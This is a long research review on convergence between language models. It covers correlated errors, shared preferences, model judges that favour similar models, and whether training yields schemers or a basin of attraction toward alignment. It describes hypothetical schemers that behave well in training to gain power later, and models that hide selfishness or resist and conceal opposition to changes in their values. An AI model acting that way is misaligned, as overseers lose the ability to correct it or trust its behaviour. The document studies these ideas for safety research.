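Two accurate models often agree because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a four-option question, two models that independently pick one of the three wrong options at random will agree a third of the time, so only agreement above that rate suggests that they have something in common.

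Kim and colleagues used the answers that models had given on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. On both leaderboards, pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs did. More accurate models also had more agreement with other models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average had about 5.5 points more agreement with a typical model, while having the same developer added 2.2 points.

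Some models from different developers may also have a common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also reflects how confident the models are. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

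similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

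Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The study covered open models available by early 2025, so the trend may not hold for today's leading systems.

### How hard questions create agreement

Both measures treat all questions as equally difficult. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each have a 90% chance of answering an easy one correctly and a 10% chance on a hard one. Each model is right half the time overall, so a baseline that considers only accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The expected figure is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), even if their results are related only through question difficulty.

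Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If one wrong option accounts for 80% of the errors on a question and the other two account for 10% each, two models that both err will give the same answer 66% of the time, more than the 60% on Helm.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) added the difficulty of each answer option to the baseline and reanalysed both leaderboards. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but they were checking whether difficulty explained the trend with accuracy, not the overall level of agreement.

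The new baseline can also hide real similarity, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't settle the question. Some unexplained agreement remained among the Hugging Face models, which were more varied. It was mostly between models that shared contributors, model families or development pipelines, so it is better evidence for similarity among related models than among unrelated ones.

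*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations don't necessarily show shared mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three models each gave heads a 50% chance on a series of fair coin tosses, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though none had made a mistake.

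Errors overlap much less in some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines four models' translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. At least one model made a major error in 150 passages, and in 132 of those only one model did. But the reviewers judged only translations flagged as outliers, so they could have missed errors that several models shared.

### Similar answers when none is wrong

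Models also agree on requests that have no correct answer, where difficulty can't explain the agreement. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that reflect meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

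In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that any two answers to the same request will look similar, even if they express different ideas. For example, one metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short sentences about time. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't account for all of the similarity. But those pairs were repeated answers from one model, so they are weak evidence of agreement between models from different developers.

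Unlike those two studies, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared the models with people. It put 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty labs, eight times each. Using single-word answers avoided the problem of measuring similarity. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

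For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with surveys in which American students listed examples. The most common answer in each category made up, on average, 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students' first responses. Only 31% of the students named oak first when listing trees. The students were a narrow group surveyed around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers.

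### Why the models agree

The most likely explanations for these shared errors and preferences are shared web data, similar post-training, training on one another's outputs, and convergence on the same best solution. These can all be true at once, and no experiment has varied them separately across developers.

Shared web data would give models similar habits before post-training. Parikh found that base models already favoured the popular answers. Given about six of the models' most popular answers in a category, base models ranked the top one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency alone does not explain the models' preferences. If they had chosen among the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text, the most popular answer would have taken 12% of responses on average, but it took 63%.

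Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the preferences come from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model still favoured comparing time to a river. Adding one training example that used the favourite image for a topic made that image much more common, but one example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect. The model needed five to seven copies of such an implausible comparison to learn it.

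Post-training affects how strongly a model favours the popular answer. In one OLMo model that Parikh tested, the popular answers' share rose from 23% to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in later stages. Part of that rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. The later of two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model was, on average, about a third as likely as the earlier one to give the same answers as other models.

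Training on other models' outputs is a plausible cause of shared preferences, but it is hard to confirm because most developers don't disclose their data. The OLMo model never chose "serendipity" before supervised fine-tuning and chose it 14% of the time afterwards. In the fine-tuning data, an artificial random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Machine-made examples like these could spread an arbitrary preference, but Parikh did not test whether removing them would change OLMo's answer.

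A common best solution would explain why accurate models agree on correct answers, but not why they share preferences on questions with no best answer, such as naming a tree. It could explain shared errors only indirectly. A model that predicts human text well should also reproduce common human mistakes, and if a test's answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will all be marked wrong. Parikh's results also count against steady convergence as models improve. When small and large models were compared separately, newer models were not reliably more conventional, and several recent Claude models were less conventional than their predecessors.

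### Whether preferences converge

For alignment, shared preferences would matter more than shared trees. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ² that best fitted the model's choices:

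probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fitted values of models from different families became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this convergence. They do not consider it good news, because no developer would intend some of the preferences they found. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. More capable models also rated future changes to their own preferences less favourably, though this doesn't show that they would resist such changes.

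Some of the convergence could come from less measurement noise. Smaller models chose less consistently, which makes their fitted values less reliable. By the formula that Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues used for refusals, two models with identical preferences would correlate at only about 0.5 if their measurements had a reliability of 0.5, and at 0.9 if the reliability were 0.9. Measured similarity could therefore rise with capability even if the underlying preferences were equally similar at every capability level.

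Critics also doubt that forced choices reveal preferences. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, they gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives equally once it had a neutral option, and cites earlier work in which small wording changes shifted answers by more than the differences between preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of the options and averaged the results, but that doesn't address the missing neutral answer. Models that handle unwelcome questions in similar ways could appear to have similar values even if they don't.

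Consistency in models' preferences is easier to reproduce. For seven newer models, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a single ranking per model in each of four subjects. The rankings correctly predict 94% of choices left out of the fitting, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests consistency more finely by varying the degree of one option. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, but current models do not always do so.

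The Center for AI Safety now publishes how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI rank people, companies and countries. Parikh describes the models' rankings as nearly identical. They show that the similarity extends to newer models, but they also come from forced choices, so the critics' objection still applies.

### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another, and shared errors weaken such checks. Suppose a model and its checker would each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.25% of questions. If the checker fails on 60% of the questions that the first model gets wrong, both fail on 3%, twelve times as many. The effect is the same whether the shared errors come from shared training or from questions that would mislead any model.

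Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

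Adding more checkers helps little if their errors are strongly correlated. When n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of r, combining them reduces error about as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were thus worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they were no more accurate than one alone.

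Variety has a drawback if it means using worse models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models' errors were more correlated than the errors of randomly chosen models. Similarly, a developer choosing a model to check another model's work will not always do better with a weaker but more unusual one.

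The same trade-off could arise between developers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan: a shared method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone then fails together. If every developer adopted the most promising alignment method and it had a hidden flaw, their models could all be misaligned in the same way, like the five runs in the earlier example that share one outcome. A rival's model would then be of little use in finding the flaw.

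Methods that look different may also fail together. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two affect a model's behavior in similar ways. Using both would therefore provide less protection than two independent safeguards.

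## Whether simplicity or counting tells us which outcome training reaches

Even if separate runs reliably converge, we can't predict from that alone which outcome they will share. Some researchers try to predict it by counting the goals that would lead a model to do well in training, and others by asking which solution is simplest. The two approaches are related, because a network's weights can usually implement a simple solution in more ways than a complicated one. Experiments on small networks suggest that this makes training more likely to reach simple solutions, but nobody has measured whether it favors aligned models or deceptive ones.

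### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument with a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It must want gold coins in the episode, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible, because it collects coins only to gain power later.
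3. In this sense, more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming is a good strategy. Carlsmith isn't sure it is, partly because training might keep changing a schemer's goal even if it behaves well. He has more doubts about the last step, which treats every suitable model as equally likely. People can build cars easily even though most arrangements of the parts aren't cars, because they don't assemble the parts at random.

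Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal to show how quickly selection can overcome a difference in number. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this requires something in training other than high reward to favour non-schemers, because both kinds of model in the argument earn high reward. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which training could select against.

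He therefore gives more weight to a looser version he calls the "hazy counting argument". A model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Based on all his arguments, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

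### The same reasoning applied to memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning neural networks should never generalise. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to handle new data correctly, while one that has merely memorised its training examples can give any output on other inputs. Far more functions are of the second kind, so counting them would lead us to expect training to almost always produce a network that has only memorised.

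They illustrate this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. If training picked a function at random from all those that fit the examples, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new sum right. In practice, networks trained on this task generalise to new sums.

Networks can also generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even though they lie close to the ones it finds.

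Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a random line drawn across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if one picks the line's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how training picks goals.

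A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of picking goals. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs reliably.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is a much stronger conclusion than their comparison with memorisation supports. The comparison shows that counting functions is unreliable. But a schemer, unlike a network that has only memorised its data, would do well on new examples of the same kind, so the success of ordinary generalisation isn't evidence against scheming.

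Their other arguments address scheming more directly. They think a model's "goal" is only a description of patterns in its behaviour, so there is no separate set of goals to count. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on seeing a subtle sign that it could escape.

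### Counting weights instead of goals

Some commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defend a version of the counting argument that takes inductive bias into account. Suppose a model's weights hold 100 bits. A function that takes 40 bits to specify leaves 60 bits free, so 2⁶⁰ settings of the weights compute it, while only 2⁴⁰ settings compute a function that takes 60 bits. If training picks weights roughly at random from those that fit the data, it is about a million times more likely to reach the simpler function.

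This version correctly predicts that networks can learn addition, because the rule for adding is much shorter than a list of arbitrary answers. But the simplest goal that leads to good behaviour in training may not be the intended one. One commenter argued that even with this weighting, solutions that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh those that generalise as intended.

Another asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out what deep learning already does well. In the CoinRun experiment, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent that had learned to go right. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned to seek the coin.

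Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of the popular argument that any number of AIs could pass the training, so nobody can know which one will result. Davis points out that many settings of the weights could pass, but they may all compute similar functions. If the result were so unpredictable, it would be hard to explain how developers can train useful assistants from predictions of human approval. Davis doesn't conclude that alignment is easy, and accepts that a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed.

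If simplicity matters, so does the size of the difference in simplicity between aligned and deceptive models. Hubinger argued a deceptive model can have a shorter goal, but Carlsmith suspects the difference is tiny. Like Kirk, he thinks an aligned model's goal can point to a concept the model already has. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, the pointer needs at most about 50 bits. At one bit per weight, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

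Fifty bits is very little storage, but in the commenters' version of the argument each free bit doubles the number of suitable weight settings. A saving of 50 bits would then favour the schemer by about 10¹⁵ to 1, unless the machinery for its extra reasoning used up the saved bits. How much a small difference in simplicity matters therefore depends on whether training samples weights in this way. Carlsmith also notes that if selection for simplicity were strong and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal even if it had never involved hydrogen, which he finds implausible.

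### How closely gradient descent resembles random sampling

Imagine drawing a network's weights at random over and over, and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Let P(f) be the chance that a random network computes the function f. Among the networks that remain, the share that compute f is

P(f) / (sum of P(g) over every function g that fits the training data)

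Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior probability of f. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared this probability with how often gradient descent finds each function. Hubinger cited their work as evidence of low path dependence.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each network started from new random weights and trained until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. The researchers then recorded its answers on 100 new images, and treated two networks as having the same function if all 100 answers matched. About 10³⁰ patterns of answers are possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results of gradient descent, and the same patterns were also the most common in the random sampling. A million samples from each method had 913 functions in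 common, which made up 97.70% of the results from gradient descent and 99.96% of those from random sampling.

This supports the idea that the network's design, rather than gradient descent, is the main source of inductive bias. Separate runs were also spread over many functions, which shows that sampling by probability doesn't have to give the same answer every time. But matching on 100 images is a weak test of whether two networks have learned the same function. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't draw enough random networks to find ones that fit the data, so they relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

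The details of training still had some influence. A mathematical approximation of gradient descent with extremely small steps missed functions that accounted for about a third of ordinary gradient descent's results.

Later studies have tried to measure the volume of different solutions, meaning how much of weight space each occupies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and move away from it in random directions until its predictions change noticeably. For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a nearly equivalent network close to it is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. An image classifier they deliberately trained to generalise badly had a smaller volume than a normal one. The method covers only networks reachable in a straight line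 from the original, and they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They hope such measurements could eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this.

Solutions that generalise better don't always have more volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained classifiers on different fractions of 60,000 handwritten digits, then compared their volumes using only a small part of the data. All the classifiers fitted this part, but those trained on more digits had smaller volumes even though they generalised far better. Measuring the volumes on more data shrank nearly all of them, but it shrank those of the poor solutions faster, until the better solutions had relatively large volumes. The pattern was less clear in two simpler tasks, where the solution that training found sometimes had a smaller volume than solutions from larger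 datasets.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Its results may explain a conflict between two earlier studies. In one, with at most 32 training examples, networks found by random guessing generalised worse than those found by gradient descent. In the other, with much more data, the most common solutions generalised about as well as gradient descent's solutions, or better.

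Randomly chosen weights would almost never fit 600 images, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics. A program repeatedly flips a few weights and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. How much steering each combination needs shows how many networks have it. Across three network designs and two sets of images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The largest network had about 150,000 weights, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

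Even an accurate count of weight settings can mispredict the outcome of training if some settings are much harder to reach than others. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that in certain simple networks, typical solutions are isolated and far apart, but training algorithms find solutions in unusual clusters. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that the isolated solutions are exponentially more numerous but generalise worse. For these networks, counting would therefore predict an isolated solution instead of the clustered kind that training finds.

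In all these experiments, good generalisation means accuracy on new data of the same kind. A schemer would pass that test, so the measurements can't show whether schemers or aligned models occupy more of weight space. The findings of Fan and colleagues do raise the concern that the intended solution could occupy a small volume if training includes few situations in which schemers and aligned models would behave differently.

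### When more data outweighs simplicity

Singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against simplicity. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. It gives each solution an approximate score,

score = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The learner prefers the solution with the lower score.

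λ describes how quickly the region around a solution shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the best in that region. If one allows only a tenth as much extra loss, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10^λ. With n examples, the data can detect differences in average loss of roughly 1/n, which leaves a volume proportional to 1/n^λ. Taking the negative logarithm of that volume gives the second term of the score, λ ln n.

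Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a complexity of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.012 and a complexity of 10. With 100,000 examples, A's score is 0.010 × 100,000 + 50 × 11.51, or about 1,576. B is less accurate, but its lower score of about 1,315 makes it the preferred solution.

| Training examples | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 212 | B |
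| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,315 | B |
| 248,000 | 3,101 | 3,100 | Nearly tied |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

The two solutions tie when the extra loss of B equals the extra complexity cost of A:

0.002n = 40 ln n, so n / ln n = 20,000 and n ≈ 248,000

The switch is abrupt because a difference of d between the scores corresponds to odds of e^d to 1. Ignoring the formula's smaller terms, the odds are more than five million to one in favour of B at 240,000 examples, and more than six million to one in favour of A at 257,000. Almost all runs of such a learner would therefore agree on B at the smaller size and on A at the larger.

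Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to alignment by treating A as a complex, aligned solution and B as a simple, misaligned one. They imagine developers who specify the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of rules. Even if only the aligned solution fits all of this perfectly, training could reach a misaligned one that fits most of it, because that solution is simpler. Emergent misalignment might be a real example of training selecting a simple, broad solution, though the fine-tuning experiments described earlier didn't measure λ.

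More data helps in this example because A predicts the data slightly better. B's extra loss of 0.002 could come from doing 2 nats worse on one example in every thousand. If developers made such examples ten times as common and nothing else changed, the extra loss would be 0.02 and the tie would come at about 20,000 examples. The effect of occasionally moving the coin in CoinRun fits this pattern, although that agent learned by reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover.

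A schemer that behaves exactly like an aligned model in training would be harder to rule out, because the two would have the same loss. The difference between their scores would be the difference in λ multiplied by ln n, so more data of the same kind would only increase the simpler model's advantage. The simpler model would be the schemer if Hubinger is right that its goal makes it simpler, or the aligned model if the machinery for scheming makes the schemer more complex overall.

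### From Bayesian learning to real training

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the same solutions. To apply the formula to training, they suppose that more training steps have a similar effect to giving the learner more examples.

As evidence, they cite a study of small transformers by Liam Carroll and colleagues. Early in training, the models approached a simple solution that generalised, and later they settled on a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The theory predicts this order, but the evidence comes from one kind of task. A preference for simplicity favoured generalisation here, but it can help or harm depending on the alternatives.

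Gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian sampler under certain conditions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists several, including small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and random variation in the gradient that changes only slowly as the weights move. Scherlis and Belrose point out that in practice this variation is stronger in directions where the loss rises steeply, which distorts the sampling. They think it is "likely false" that real training samples from the Bayesian posterior, though they find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume.

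Time is another obstacle. If you gently shake a bumpy surface forever, a marble on it will visit every hollow and spend the most time in the deep, wide ones. Without shaking, the marble stays in the first hollow it rolls into. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes a similar point mathematically, that training without noise can end in a different state from Bayesian sampling with almost no noise. Real training has some noise, but according to Scherlis and Belrose, even an algorithm designed for Bayesian sampling would take unrealistically long to explore a deep network's weights properly.

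The theory's predictions are also hard to check in large models. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests methods of sampling around a solution on networks simple enough that researchers can calculate λ exactly, but for a language model they have to estimate it. They would also need an aligned model and a schemer to compare, and a way to tell them apart.

Post-training departs even further from the theory's assumptions. It starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, so solutions close to that starting point may have an advantage that λ doesn't capture. The formula also assumes the model can't affect which examples it sees, but in reinforcement learning it does.

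## Whether a nearly aligned model would move towards alignment

A capable model might influence its training not only through the examples it sees but also by pointing out faults in its goals or helping to design its successor. Some researchers therefore argue that developers don't have to get a model's goals exactly right, because a model that is close enough to aligned will help to correct the remaining faults. On this view alignment is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. (This is a basin of goals, not a loss basin.)

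The claim that a nearly aligned model would move towards alignment is separate from the claim that training runs converge to similar models. Ten runs could produce models that each have a different fault and would correct it, or identical models that share a fault and would never correct it.

As a simple illustration, suppose a model starts with 10 faults, and each round of correction removes half of them but introduces a new one:

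faults after a round = 0.5 × faults before it + 1

The number of faults falls from 10 to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2. It also approaches 2 if the model starts with 4 faults. But if nobody can detect 3 of the original 10 faults, those 3 survive every round and the total approaches 5.

### From corrigibility to a basin of attraction

Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. The agent he has in mind acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, and it can predict this without a detailed understanding of human values.

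Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of human preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to know them better. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because the agent would tend to correct small errors.

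He accepts that some small changes to an agent would still take it out of the ravine, and that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that cooperates only because it happens to share the overseer's long-term values. A slight difference in values would make that agent and the overseer adversaries.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai points out that the overseer's preferences may be distorted, for example by an ideology or an unwillingness to hear counterarguments. A corrigible AI could then faithfully learn the overseer's mistakes. A good outcome would also require a basin of attraction around the overseer's true values, so that people and AI together could correct human errors. But if that basin exists, other approaches to alignment could also start from roughly correct values, so corrigibility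 would lose some of its advantage.

One commenter on Dai's post guessed that the basin is very thin in some dimensions and very thick in others. Another doubted that it leads to only one end point, because over several generations an AI would shape the society that people grow up in, and those people would in turn correct the AI. Steps that each seemed reasonable at the time could therefore lead to any of several stable outcomes, some of them terrible by present standards.

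*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, a LessWrong post from early 2024, extends the argument to almost any roughly aligned model. To be in the basin, a model has to accept four points:

1. Fallible people gave it its goals, so the goals may be wrong.
2. Those people would want its goals to match theirs as closely as possible.
3. Because people built it, any mismatch is a design fault that someone should correct.
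4. If its wishes conflict with theirs, it should do what they want.

A model that judges changes to its goals by its current goals will always reject them. The post argues that this judgement is worthless if the current goals may be faulty. Its author thinks developers would have to make a drastic mistake to miss the basin, like leaving the wings off an aircraft. As evidence, the post cites GPT-4, which agreed that people would want a misaligned AI to correct its goals and listed ways to help it do so. But the author also counts an AI as "corrected" if AIs wipe out humanity, realise this was a mistake and then recreate humanity.

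### Slight selfishness and hidden values

A commenter objected that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and GPT-4's answer is evidence only of knowledge. The first two of the four points are facts a model could learn from text, but the fourth is a motive, and giving a model that motive is much of the alignment problem.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), a follow-up by the same author, accepts that the model must already care about what people want, remain willing to change its goals after repeated updates, and make overall progress without leaving the basin. It describes the last requirement as a large and challenging research project.

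Another commenter on the original post suggested that the basin could overlap with others. A model might be mostly aligned but a little selfish, and clever enough to hide it. It might also be paternalistic, or resist changes to its values and hide that resistance. The author replied that slight selfishness gives a model no reason to become more selfish, because it would need an ideal of selfishness to move towards. The commenter thought that such a model would be more likely to protect or strengthen its selfish side than to weaken it, and would try to hide its real desires if it expected developers to delete it on discovering them.

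Even a small amount of selfishness may be enough to prevent correction, so the objection doesn't require selfishness to grow. The author eventually conceded that a model that had absorbed enough selfishness from human text might not accept the argument for correcting it. The edge of the basin would then depend on how selfish the model is. Language models probably pick up some selfishness in pretraining, and nobody has measured how much would prevent correction.

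Unselfish goals can also give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, as with Hubinger's coin-seeking agent. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partially learned goals do this, and proposes a way to remove the incentive. The agent predicts how much reward each action would earn if it could block updates without penalty, then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning further ahead. Since the prediction already assumes that the agent can block updates this way, it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated grids, and in language models that received it as an instruction. It may therefore be possible to design goals that lead an AI to accept correction, but most goals would not do so by default.

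### What would do the pulling

Alignment would be an attractor only if something in training or in the model's later use pulled the model towards it, as gravity pulls a marble to the bottom of a bowl. Similarly, capable models would be drawn towards misalignment however developers train them only if something pulled them that way.

Gradient descent is one process that might move a nearly aligned model towards alignment. A model that has learned never to lie will lose reward if its training includes a case where it should lie to protect someone from a murderer, and it can then learn the exception. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler and so do the corrections. But gradient descent only corrects faults that reduce the reward. If developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, gradient descent could push a model towards it, but corrigibility depends partly on motives,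 which developers can't measure directly.

Developers could also correct the model with its help. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that they would soon run out of faults they can see. He compares them to engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, but after that the engineers need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory.

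The equivalent of the storm comes when an AI has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Even an honest model may not be able to warn developers how it would behave then, because it can only speculate. Training the model against examples of bad behaviour may remove the cause, or may only teach it to pass the test. Gillen accepts that each fix slightly improves the odds but considers the overall approach almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining faults that testing would miss, and acknowledges that doing so can overstate the risk.

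### Asking models what they would change

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a post from December 2025, tries to test the idea with 22 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model rated how much it would want developers to give it more of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). It also rated having less of each trait and answered every question five times, which gave about 1,700 answers per model.

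The author then scored each trait from −2 to +2 for alignment and correlated these scores with the models' answers. Aligned traits also tend to have pleasant names, so a model could do well just by favouring nice words. To allow for this, the author used ratings of how pleasant people find each word and calculated a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

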